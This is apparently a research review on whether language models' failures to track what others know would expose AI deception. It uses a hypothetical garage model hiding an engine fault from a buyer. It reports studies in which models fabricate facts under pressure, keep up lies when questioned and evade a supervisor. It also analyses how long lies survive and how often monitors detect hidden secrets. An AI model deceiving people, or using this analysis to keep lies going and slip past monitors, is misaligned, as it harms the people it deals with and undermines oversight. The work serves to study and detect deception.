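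The average overstates how much rules improve predictions of behaviour. Of the four benchmarks, only BigToM tests the link from beliefs to actions, and rules improved on free-form thinking there by just 0.3 points for the 7B model and 1.1 for the 14B model. Both models had already scored above 92%, so they had little room to improve. They gained 10 to 12 points on HiToM and ToMi, which both have shortcuts. An if-then rule is a natural way to write down a shortcut, and the reward requires only that the rule contain "if" followed by some text. On OpenToM, which passed the audit, the gains were 4.6 and 1.8 points.

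The rules do seem to contain some useful information. When Oh and colleagues added them to the prompts of another model, GPT-4o-mini, rules from models with at least 3 billion weights usually raised its accuracy, while rules from smaller models lowered it.

### Task, effort and model generation

The findings conflict less when we separate answering questions about a person from writing for that person. When the question is what somebody believes and the story contains the answer, reasoning usually helps, at least with one layer of belief. When a model has to write something, it must decide what to reason about, and it uses its reasoning for whatever it takes the task to be. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 apparently used theirs to respect the character's limits, while GLM-4.7-Flash used its own to answer the companion's question. The garage's model would similarly have to reason about what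 Priya could infer from its reply, and not only about how to get the owner a better price.

The evidence that more reasoning effort hurts performance is weak. The large drop for o3 occurred only on HiToM, where a shortcut, long lists of options and possibly a length limit affect the scores. o3-mini's results are more worrying because more effort improved one kind of answer and worsened another.

Newer models may also make better use of extra thinking, but these studies can't show that. Gong and colleagues' models are one or two generations old, and Zhong and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, trained small models from 2024. Sonnet 5.5 is the only recent proprietary model whose leaks Zhang measured at two levels of effort. That test used a single prompt format, and at low effort Sonnet's leak varied with the format, so the garage owner couldn't assume that high effort would keep the leak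 at 3 percentage points in his own system.

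## Can prompts or filters keep the two kinds of knowledge apart?

Without instructions on how to reason, a model may focus on something other than what Priya knows. Prompting can get it to work out what she knows first. Before the model starts writing, software can go further and remove whatever she hasn't seen.

### Asking what the person knows first

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) splits a false-belief question into two prompts. The idea comes from simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. Suppose Jim puts a ball in a box, and Avi moves it to a basket while Jim isn't looking. The first prompt gives the model the story and asks which events Jim knows about. The model should answer only that Jim put the ball in the box. The second prompt replaces the story with that answer and asks where Jim thinks the ball is.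 If the first answer was correct, the second prompt doesn't mention the basket.

On false-belief questions from ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne stories built from templates, GPT-4 scored 25.5% when asked directly, 74.3% when told to reason step by step, and 87.8% with the two prompts. The two prompts raised GPT-3.5's score from 67.3% to 81.0%, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 34.0%. Llama 2 13B did slightly worse with the two prompts than when asked directly. GPT-3.5 gained much less when Wilf and colleagues put both steps into a single prompt, which leaves the sentence about the basket in the context when the model answers.

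Two prompts could help either because the model gets a better account of who saw what or because the rest of the story is gone. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, separated these explanations by labelling every sentence in ToMi and every remark in FANToM with the people who perceived it. Eight models from that period could mostly produce such labels themselves, averaging 78% accuracy on ToMi and 93% on FANToM. Jung and colleagues then gave five of the models the correct labels, once with the full story and once after a program had deleted everything the character missed. The table gives the percentage of ToMi's false-belief questions that each model answered correctly.

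| Model | Full story with correct labels | Only what the character perceived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 32.0 | 98.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7 | 97.0 |

Several models still failed when given the full story, which contained everything they needed to work out the belief. So inferring that an observer doesn't believe something is a separate problem from noticing that she didn't see it. Jung and colleagues attribute the inference problem to weak inhibitory control, the ability to block out irrelevant information.

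Deletion didn't fully solve the problem either. On FANToM's conversations with false beliefs, it raised GPT-4o's "All" score from 0.6% to 57.1% but Claude 3 Sonnet's only from 0.9% to 5.8%. In the ToMi stories where the character had seen everything relevant, four of the five models did worse with the shortened text, including GPT-4o, which fell from 85.4% to 66.0%.

### Stating what the person doesn't know

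When a model does the deleting, it can also delete the wrong thing. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which a radish is in a crate, Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. Asked what Liam knows, GPT-3.5 kept only the sentences about Liam entering and leaving. It had deleted the sentence saying the radish was in the crate, and it answered that Liam would look in the bottle.

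Jeon and Lee labeled the events a character missed instead of deleting them. In stories from ToMi, they put "Liam does not know that" in front of each event the character Liam had missed. Models did much better on false-belief questions and no worse on questions where the character's belief was true. Their method, PICTURE, therefore asks the model to write out what the character knows and doesn't know, then think step by step. A second prompt extracts the answer from this reasoning.

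They tested PICTURE on four models and three benchmarks. On false-belief questions, it beat the best rival prompt in each test by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The table shows the percentage correct for two of the models. The FANToM figures are for single questions, so they aren't comparable with the "All" scores.

| Model and method | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 56.1 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
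| GPT-3.5, delete and then answer | 70.4 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5, PICTURE | 86.0 | 83.5 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 90.2 | 83.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o, delete and then answer | 91.5 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o, PICTURE | 96.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 |

GPT-3.5 did much worse on FANToM with deletion than with reasoning alone. Jeon and Lee blame the strict output format that deletion requires, because a model can reason badly when it also has to reproduce selected parts of a text exactly. They examined GPT-3.5's work on 50 ToMi questions for errors. With deletion, it treated events the character had missed as known in 18% of cases, and events the character knew as unknown in 30%. With PICTURE, the figures were 2% and 6%. Adding step-by-step reasoning after the deletion closed only part of the gap, so PICTURE's advantage doesn't come from extra thinking alone.

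These are still tests with a named character and a direct question about that character's mind. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, object that earlier prompting methods specialise in stories where something in the world changes. Nothing changes in the van sale. Priya has never read the note, and nobody asks the model what she believes.

### Filters for a character's speech

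Zhang's role-play scenes are closer to that situation, because the model has to speak, not just answer questions. In these scenes, a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand cut the leak rate by about 20 percentage points, from over 80%. It also cut permitted use by 9 points, where permitted use is the share of replies that pass on a fact the character is allowed to know.

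Zhang then tried a version of the two-step method. The model first had to "list only what X can perceive and understand right now" and then reply from the list. This lowered the leak by 64.7% on average, so a leak of 70 pp would fall to about 25 pp, and permitted use barely changed. Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B kept the secret out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing. Other models often included the secret, so the list presented it to them again as something the character knew. GLM-4.7-Flash named the secret in 91% of its lists for speech the character couldn't understand, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 53%. Six models listed speech as heard when the character hadn't heard it, in 39% to 93% of cases.

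Zhang also compared methods on six models. In one, the model was asked to filter the scene itself before speaking. In another, ordinary software did the filtering, building the model's input from the scene's record of who could hear, see and understand what. Leaks are in percentage points and permitted use is a percentage.

| What the model worked from | Leak, unheard speech | Permitted use, audible speech | Leak, private messages | Permitted use, messages to the character |
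|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 57.2 | 89.7 | 56.8 | 94.2 |
| Whole scene plus a written rule | 34.4 | 93.4 | 31.3 | 96.8 |
| Its own filtered version | 47.7 | 93.5 | 4.8 | 53.0 |
| View built by outside software | 0.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 90.9 |

The models' own filters let most of the unheard speech through, but they removed private messages so thoroughly that characters often couldn't report messages addressed to them. Qwen3.8-27B's filter reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese, and the model's permitted use in those scenes fell from 86% to zero.

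Across all 11 open-weight models, the software's view cut the average leak from 60.7 pp to zero and left permitted use unchanged. It also stopped the secret from influencing where characters chose to search. When a character sees only part of an event, the software describes that part. For example, if a character sees someone hide an object but can't make out what or where, the view reads "Alex appears to put something away." Simply deleting what the character missed also stopped the leak, but in a test of four models the characters then mentioned the visible part of the event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the view.

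The zero is not very surprising, since a model can't repeat a sentence that it never received. The hard part is getting correct records of who has read or heard what, which Zhang assumes are available. A game already keeps these records, but for an email thread or a conversation someone has to work them out. Yi and colleagues built a system to do this from text, and it sometimes got the records wrong. Where no reliable records exist, Zhang suggests listing first and checking the list for the secret. For the garage, a program could at least search the list for £6,000 before the model replies to Priya.

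### Decoys and rewritten hints

Some remedies leave the secret in the prompt but try to weaken its influence. Holtzman and West told models to keep a secret word, such as "violin", out of a story and to focus instead on a second word, such as "copper", without mentioning that one either.

The decoy often leaked in place of the secret. With a decoy, the rate at which readers matched Llama 4's stories to the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, but they matched the stories to the decoy 71% of the time. For DeepSeek and Opus, the rate for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points, and the rate for the decoy was between 58% and 74%. Sonnet's leak didn't shift to the decoy.

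In the naming test, readers of 75 stories written with a decoy found the secret 12 times, the decoy nine times, and never both for the same story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept or the other. The numbers are too small to show this, because even if the two were unrelated, we would expect readers to find both in only one or two stories.

A decoy might suit a secret that has nothing to do with the task, although leaving such a secret out of the prompt would be safer. In a negotiation, a decoy could cause trouble, though nobody has tested this. If the owner told the model to think about £6,800 instead of £6,000, its counter-offers might drift towards £6,800 and it might lose a sale he wanted.

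In SNEAK, the word-hinting game, the model can't ignore the secret, because an ally has to recognise from the hint that the sender knows it. Avsian and Heck had models write a hint and then a second one based on the first, which should be more indirect. A model that began with "fetch" for "dog" might end up with "stick". The table shows results with and without this step.

| Model | Utility (ally recognises the hint) | Leakage (outsider guesses the secret) | Score |
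|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 → 63.3 | 59.2 → 26.4 | 34.9 → 40.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.8 → 77.1 | 67.8 → 47.0 | 25.6 → 33.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 → 84.6 | 49.9 → 68.2 | 21.0 → 22.6 |

Gemma and Qwen gave away less but were also less useful to the ally. On average the benefit outweighed the loss, and Gemma's 40.8 was the best score any model reached with any method. Gemma's score rose with two of the three models that played the listeners, but fell from 39.4 to 33.2 with the third because that ally often no longer recognised the hint. GPT-5.4 instead became clearer to both listeners, much as it did when asked to reason step by step.

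### Facts the model has to use

Removing a remark that a game character didn't hear does no harm, because the character has no use for it. The £6,000 is harder to remove because the model has to act on it. The owner could give the figure to an ordinary program instead. When Priya offers £5,900, the model would pass the offer to the program, which would return a yes or a no. The model couldn't then mention the figure or hint at it in its wording, although a patient buyer could still work it out from the answers. This works only because the model needs just a yes or a no to each offer.

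This method doesn't work for the cracked cylinder head if the model is supposed to deceive Priya about it. If the owner keeps the crack from the model, it will tell her in good faith that it knows of no fault, so the owner is misleading her, not the model. The model will also agree if she asks to bring a mechanic, since it has no reason to put her off. To keep her from finding out, it would have to know which questions and tests to steer her away from, so the crack would have to be in its context while it writes to her. The hangman host likewise needs its word in context while it responds to guesses.

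A model that deceived someone on its own initiative would therefore have to use the weaker remedies, which leave the fact in its input, such as listing what the other person knows and doesn't know. Jeon and Lee warn that better reasoning about false beliefs could be misused in deceptive dialogue systems, but their tests measured answers to questions. In Zhang's scenes, open-weight models given a rule about what the character knows still leaked at over 60 percentage points on average. The proprietary models in those scenes are stronger evidence that a model can manage without a filter, because they rarely leaked the secret even though it was in their input.

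## What must a model track to keep someone deceived?

The garage's model could mislead Priya for a day with one false sentence about the cracked cylinder head. To keep her misled until she pays, it has to fit everything else it writes to what she believes. If she says her brother saw white smoke from the exhaust, the model has to recognise that she now has evidence against its claim. If she asks why the price is low, it has to give a reason other than the real one. It also has to avoid any remark that only somebody who knew about the crack would make.

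Models often make mistakes at this kind of tracking, which suggests a reassuring argument:

1. To keep up a false impression, a model must track what the observer has seen and heard.
2. Models make mistakes when they do this.
3. The mistakes show in what the observer reads.
4. The observer notices them and recognises them as signs of deception.
5. The mistakes are therefore a barrier to keeping people deceived.

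If any of the first four statements is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. All four are true in some situations and false in others.

### Is theory of mind necessary?

The claim that deceiving someone requires tracking their beliefs goes back to Wimmer and Perner. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) restate it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, someone who deceives on purpose plans to use another person's false belief, so they must understand that people can have false beliefs.

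*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), lists theory of mind among the capabilities that deception requires, which also include planning, persuasion and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it). *From Hallucination to Scheming*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), calls deception strategic only if the system has an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance that objective, and chooses its words for that reason. Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a strategic deceiver to encode the recipient's beliefs as well as the truth it is hiding.

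*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system needs undesirable objectives, strategic reasoning and situational awareness to scheme against the people evaluating it. The list doesn't include theory of mind, and some of the paper's examples require even less. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. The software tracked whether a test was running, but not what the inspectors believed.

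Volkswagen's engineers worked out in advance what the inspectors would see, but in another of the examples, nobody did. Researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to avoid ones that replicated quickly, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others. The organisms kept up a false impression without representing an observer.

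Both tricks worked because the check was predictable. Priya, by contrast, can ask anything, bring her brother or send a photograph of the exhaust. So deception doesn't always require theory of mind, but it is hard to see how a model could defend a particular lie against unpredictable questions without theory of mind or something that serves the same function.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Chen and colleagues count a message as deceptive if the recipient forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, the recipient acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender gains or could gain. They deliberately leave intention out of the definition. A model that had learned which answers please buyers could therefore meet it without considering what Priya believes. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that deception requires theory of mind.

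### Telling a lie and keeping it up

Children's lies suggest that starting a deception takes less understanding than continuing one. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) cite experiments in which children began to lie spontaneously between the ages of two and three. *Small-scale deceit* (1989) studied how 50 children aged two and a half to five mislead others in a hide-and-seek board game, and disputes the view that children under four can't deceive. Yet most children of two or three fail false-belief tests, so either a simple lie doesn't require the understanding those tests measure, or the tests underestimate young children.

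Keeping up a lie is harder than telling one. In *Lying in the Elementary School Years* (Talwar, Gordon and Lee, 2007), experimenters left 172 children aged 6 to 11 alone with the answer to a trivia question and asked them not to look. Half looked. Children who denied it could still give themselves away under follow-up questions, for example by showing that they knew the answer. To pretend not to know, a child has to work out what the adult would conclude from anything the child seems to know.

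To maintain a lie, a person must keep later statements consistent with it, an ability psychologists call semantic leakage control. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022) review studies that link telling a lie to first-order theory of mind (reasoning about what another person believes) and maintaining it to second-order theory of mind (reasoning about what that person believes you know). They also ran a trivia game with 196 children aged 9 to 11, and found that those who better understood that people can interpret the same thing differently were better at maintaining their lies.

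The van sale also requires the model to track second-order beliefs. If it writes "you needn't worry about the coolant" before Priya has mentioned coolant, it doesn't disclose the crack, but she may ask why it raised the subject. To avoid this, the model has to consider what she thinks it knows, as well as what she thinks about the engine.

Top and colleagues say that successful lies require theory of mind, but the studies they cite show only that the two abilities are correlated in children. *Little Liars* (Lee, 2013), a review of two decades of research, also gives children's understanding of mental states a central role in lying. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying in Children* (2021) followed children for about eight months. Understanding that other people want different things predicted how their lying developed, while understanding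 that others lack a fact predicted it only marginally, and understanding false beliefs didn't predict it. Prodan and colleagues describe the earlier findings as mixed.

Language models have been able to tell a simple lie for some time. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to a different room, while an older GPT-3 model failed. The burglar asks only one question, so the model doesn't have to deal with him when he returns without finding the item.

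### Do models make these mistakes when they deceive?

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) argue in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* that safety testing should include theory of mind. They tested open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI on stories, including some in which a character hides an inconvenient truth. Across these models, reading comprehension had improved more than theory of mind, and accuracy fell as the tasks got harder. They concluded that none of the models could yet scheme.

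That conclusion holds only if scheming requires theory of mind, and the digital organisms show that some sustained deception does not require it. It also holds only if a model's answers about story characters predict how the model would treat someone it is talking to. Aoshima and Akiyama acknowledge that those answers may not predict this, and leave tests of live interaction for later work.

The same gap affects most of the evidence that models make tracking mistakes. Zhang's role-playing models had no reason to mislead their companions, and FANToM's models were bystanders. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 almost never leaked information in Zhang's scenes, so it is already doubtful that the best models make these mistakes in short scenes with a clear record of who heard what. A long conversation in which the model has to work out what Priya has seen would be a harder test.

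### Saying nothing, or only true things

A model could also mislead Priya without lying. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication (stating something false) from omission and from what they call pragmatic distortion, where true statements mislead through emphasis or implication. The model could say nothing about the cylinder head, or it could write that the van passed its last roadworthiness test and pulls well uphill, and leave her to conclude that the engine is sound.

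Silence looks like a serious objection to the argument because it seems to need no tracking. If Priya already assumes that the engine is sound and never asks, the model can keep her mistaken by following a rule not to discuss engines, and it needs no information about her to do so.

But the model still has to talk about the van. According to *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence*, people who conceal something have to work out and remember what they can share without accidentally revealing it. The model would have to notice, for example, that a harmless question about the heater can lead to the engine's cooling system. And if Priya asks directly about the engine, she can learn something from a refusal to answer. The garage could avoid this by having the model refuse such questions about every vehicle. Priya would then learn nothing from the refusal, but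 she would have no assurance about the engine and more reason to pay for an inspection.

Misleading with true statements requires a model to track more than lying does, because it works only if the model correctly predicts what Priya will infer. Shi and colleagues warn that strategic deceivers may prefer this method because simple fact-checking can't catch it. But a model that misjudges what people infer might alert Priya by stressing the wrong detail.

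There is little direct evidence on how well models do either. Shi and colleagues examined 50 deception benchmarks. All of them tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on pragmatic distortion.

### How long a lie survives

The tracking mistakes that matter here are those that lead the model to state or imply the hidden fact in a reply. Even if any one reply is unlikely to do this, the risk grows over a long conversation. Other mistakes may reveal nothing. A wrong forecast of Priya's offer goes only to the owner, and a model that underestimates what she knows may just explain something twice.

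Let p be the chance that any single reply gives the fact away, and n the number of replies. If p stays the same and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that the fact stays hidden throughout is:

(1 − p)^n

The table works this out for two values of p, which are illustrations and not measurements.

| Number of replies (n) | Fact still hidden, p = 2% | Fact still hidden, p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
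| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |

A model that slips in one reply out of 50 will probably reveal the crack during a long negotiation. One that slips a tenth as often can keep a lie going about ten times as long. If the garage told the same lie to 1,000 buyers, with 50 replies to each, the second model would still reveal the crack to about 95 of them. That would matter most if the buyers could talk to each other.

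The formula also assumes that Priya notices every slip. If she notices only one in ten, the effect is the same as if the model slipped a tenth as often. The chance of exposure in each reply falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that the lie lasts 50 replies rises from 36% to 90%.

In practice, p probably varies between conversations. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, leaked often with one layout of the scene record and hardly at all with another. Suppose p is 4% in half of all conversations and zero in the rest. The average is still 2%, but the fact now stays hidden for 50 replies in 56% of conversations. So when leaks are concentrated in certain settings, the average makes lies look less likely to last than they are.

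Kovařík and colleagues use the same formula to show how assuming a fixed chance of misbehaviour can mislead developers. In their example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would prefer to write insecure code once released. The company assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in a random 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the company would put the chance that it is misaligned below 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant that could recognise tests would behave well in all of them, so passing would be very weak evidence that it is aligned.

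A fixed chance is more reasonable for leaks, because a model that is keeping a secret leaks it by accident. The model may still write more carefully when a question comes close to the secret, which would make p vary within a conversation.

### Finding a secret across many texts

A suspicious reader can look for subtler traces of a secret than outright disclosure. In one test, Holtzman and West showed a reader two stories of about 450 words each, both written by the same model, which had a secret word in its prompt for only one of them. The reader had to pick that story. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the stories, another copy of Opus chose correctly 80.2% of the time.

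Someone checking real messages usually has no innocent version to compare them with. We can use signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, to estimate how well the same reader would do with one text at a time. Suppose the reader gives every text a suspicion score, and the scores for texts with and without a secret form two bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for texts with a secret. The sensitivity d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.

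When a reader compares two texts, the difference between their scores varies √2 times as much as a single score does. This gives:

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For Opus, z(0.802) is about 0.85, so d′ is about 1.2.

With single texts, the reader has to pick a score above which to raise the alarm. To flag only 1% of innocent texts, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The average text with a secret is only 1.2 above it, so most of these texts fall short. The share that the reader catches is:

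Φ(d′ − 2.33) = Φ(−1.13) ≈ 13%

Φ reverses z, converting a position on the curve back into a share. So a reader who chooses correctly between two texts 80% of the time would catch only about one secret in eight when reading single texts.

Reading more texts by the same writer helps a lot. If the reader adds up the scores of ten independent texts, the gap between the averages grows tenfold, but the spread grows only by a factor of √10, about 3.2. The sensitivity rises from 1.2 to about 3.8, and the reader catches 93% of the writers with a secret while still wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Grok 4's stories were harder to tell apart, with 59.7% correct choices. By the same calculation, the reader would catch about 2% of the writers with a secret from one text and 11% from ten.

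These are also illustrations, and their assumptions may be wrong. Ten texts by one model are rarely independent, because models reuse the same settings and phrases. If the scores of the ten Opus texts had a correlation of just 0.2, the reader would catch about 48% of the writers instead of 93%.

The two bell curves may also differ in width. Scores probably vary more among texts with a secret, because some stories, like the one Opus wrote for "lighthouse", make their word obvious at once while others hide it well. If scores varied 1.5 times as much among these texts as among the rest, the same 80.2% would mean that the reader catches about 30% of single texts, more than if the widths were equal. Nearly all of the extra catches would be obvious cases.

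The 80.2% may be a poor guide to other kinds of writing. Short jokes revealed nothing, so their d′ is about zero and reading ten would be no better than reading one. Messages arranging a van viewing are probably closer to the jokes than to the stories. The two kinds of story may also differ for reasons unrelated to the hidden word, because the prompt for the stories without a secret told Opus only that it was a creative writer.

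### What an observer makes of a slip

Top and colleagues describe truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest and often don't consider deception until something makes them suspicious. It also holds that people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or new evidence. The theory is about people listening to people, and readers may trust a model more or less than they trust a person.

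A slip can itself make somebody suspicious, and a written conversation can be reread later. If the engine fails a week after the sale, Priya can go back and find the odd remark about coolant. By then she has already been deceived, but the record could protect the next buyer. An automatic monitor that reads every message doesn't have to trust the writer by default, but most messages are innocent, so its false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. If 100 texts out of 10,000 hide a secret, a monitor that catches 13% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 13 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

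A detector may correctly flag that a model is hiding something when the model isn't deceiving anyone. Holtzman and West's reader only had to tell that the writer had a secret. The garage's model is keeping the £6,000 secret for ordinary commercial reasons, and a detector of hidden information would respond to that as well as to the crack.

A deceptive model's mistakes can also pass for honest ones, because models regularly hallucinate, confidently stating false things where they have gaps in their knowledge. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a system trying to deceive evaluators might favour misbehaviour that the evaluators could put down to an honest mistake. If Priya asks about the coolant remark, the model could apologise and say it had confused her van with another. In *Truthful but Misleading*, children who had cheated in a knowledge test and had to explain their impossible success similarly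 credited their ability or luck, or changed the subject. The older children credited luck or changed the subject more often than the younger ones.

This excuse becomes less believable when the slips share a pattern. A confused model would sometimes mention faults that the van doesn't have, such as a worn clutch. A model that knows about the crack would keep returning to coolant, overheating and the cylinder head. Priya can't check the pattern without examining the van, but she can be worried enough to bring a mechanic without deciding whether the model is lying.

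So the argument doesn't always depend on an observer interpreting the mistakes correctly. A buyer can protect herself by checking the fact, whether the model was deceptive or just unreliable, but a developer deciding what to do about the model needs to know which it was. Shi and colleagues say that changes to training can reduce misleading answers that arise as a side effect of it, while strategic deception calls for limits on the system's objectives and its awareness of its situation. They suggest comparing how a model behaves when it has something to gain from misleading people and when it doesn't. The garage owner could try this by running the same conversations with the crack in the note and with a sound engine. Priya can't make this comparison because she sees only one of the two versions.

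## Do these mistakes expose models that deceive?

Suppose the garage's model has told Priya that her cracked engine is sound. She could discover the lie because the model makes an odd remark about coolant, because it admits the truth when she asks, or because a mechanic looks at the engine. Only the odd remark comes from a failure to keep the model's knowledge apart from hers. A model that confesses may know what she believes, and a mechanic would find the crack however carefully the model wrote. So when a deception fails, we also need to know how it was discovered.

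### A consultant and its supervisor

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a long working relationship between two models. One model, the performer, acts as a consultant to a start-up that sells business software and works through 14 tasks, such as analysing customer interviews and planning the launch. Each task builds on earlier ones. The other model, the supervisor, reviews every attempt and either accepts it or asks for changes, with at most three attempts per task.

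About half of the tasks include an event that puts pressure on the performer. In one, investors threaten to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks. After the last task, a third model, the auditor, reads the whole history and decides which attempts were deceptive, looking for invented facts, hidden problems and evasive answers.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 models as the performer, with 20 runs each. In the table, the deception rate is the share of attempts that the auditor marked as deceptive. Trust is the supervisor's average score for the performer's honesty and reliability. The score starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1.

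| Performer | Deception rate (%) | Supervisor's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 31.3 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5 | −0.21 |
| o3 | 41.4 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.3 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | −0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2 | −0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.3 | −0.90 |

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Invented facts were the main form of deception for all of them. In a second set of tasks, about planning a student programming event, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-4o ranked in the same order but had higher rates, from 55.7% to 89.0%.

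The auditor's labels are reasonably reliable. On 155 attempts, its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the auditor couldn't see the performers' reasoning, so it inferred an intention to mislead from the circumstances, mainly whether the performer had something to gain. A model that honestly hallucinated a convenient figure could look the same as one that made it up on purpose.

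### How the deception grew

Xu and colleagues describe a "chain of deception" in which small lapses lead to larger ones. Qwen3-235B cited company files from earlier tasks in its third task without saying where they came from, and the supervisor approved the work. In the next task, the board demanded proof that the product was ready for large customers, and Qwen3-235B linked 33% of customer losses to other business software, citing a file that doesn't contain the figure. This is a single example, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether the supervisor noticed the invented number.

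Pressure made deception more common. DeepSeek V3.1 deceived in 20.7% of attempts when the event was mild and 47.8% when it was critical. GPT-4o's rate rose from 45.8% to 64.7% between low and high pressure, then fell to 50.6% at the critical level, where it tended to respond with a statement about being honest. The GPT-4o figures have margins of error of 7 to 15 points, so the fall may be due to chance. The rise for DeepSeek V3.1 is some evidence that the auditor was detecting more than ordinary hallucination, although responding to urgent events may also require facts that the files don't contain.

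Models that needed more attempts to finish the tasks also deceived more often (a correlation of 0.72). Xu and colleagues think that weaker models fail to satisfy the supervisor and resort to deception. Deception could also cause the extra attempts, because the supervisor is told to reject work in which it finds serious deception, and a model that gets caught has to try again.

An auditor flags more deception when it can see earlier messages. For four of the models, Xu and colleagues compared the usual auditor, which sees the full history, with one that judged only the attempt immediately after each event. On average, the share of attempts marked deceptive was 7.1 percentage points higher with the full history, and for GPT-4o it was 12.6 points higher. The supervisor's memory falls between the two, since it keeps the last seven exchanges word for word and only summaries of the rest.

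### What the supervisor noticed

Models that deceived more generally earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.80 between the table's two columns across the 11 models. But o3 deceived almost twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and earned more trust. The supervisor also trusted gpt-oss-120b about as much as DeepSeek V3.1, which deceived less than half as often. Either some models' deceptions were harder to spot, or the supervisor gave them credit for good work.

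The trust score can't separate these explanations, because under the supervisor's instructions consistently poor work can lower trust too. The instructions also tell the supervisor to watch for falsehoods, concealment and evasion, so it is likely to be more suspicious than Priya.

In one case, the supervisor caught Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicting itself. During the eighth task, the supervisor told Gemini to cite only the files provided for that task, or to say which round an older file came from. Two tasks later, Gemini claimed to have "internalized the requirements" for careful citation, and again cited an old file without saying so. The supervisor pointed out the contradiction, but Gemini did the same thing in the thirteenth task.

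The supervisor knew which files it had provided, which is how it caught Gemini. It isn't clear that Gemini misjudged what the supervisor knew, because the supervisor had already told it that the citation was a problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a useful comparison. A dog may learn to whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned that whining opens the door, and isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Gemini's repeated claims look more like this than like a plan based on what the supervisor knew.

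Xu and colleagues found that deception often reduced the supervisor's trust in the performer, but their study does not show whether the performer's mistakes about the supervisor's knowledge were the reason. They did not record which deceptive attempts the supervisor caught or what gave each one away, and they did not test what the performer thought the supervisor knew. To check for such mistakes, researchers could copy the conversation at each deceptive attempt and, in the copy, ask the performer which files the supervisor has seen and what it would conclude from them.

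### Does a model confess when somebody asks?

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to answer questions falsely, using only questions it normally got right. When they asked follow-up questions, it reaffirmed the lie in more than 80% of cases, although they hadn't told it to. The figure rose above 90% when they had it plan the lie in private reasoning first. In one transcript, it wrote in that reasoning that the answer was wrong, then decided to call it accurate to defend the earlier lie.

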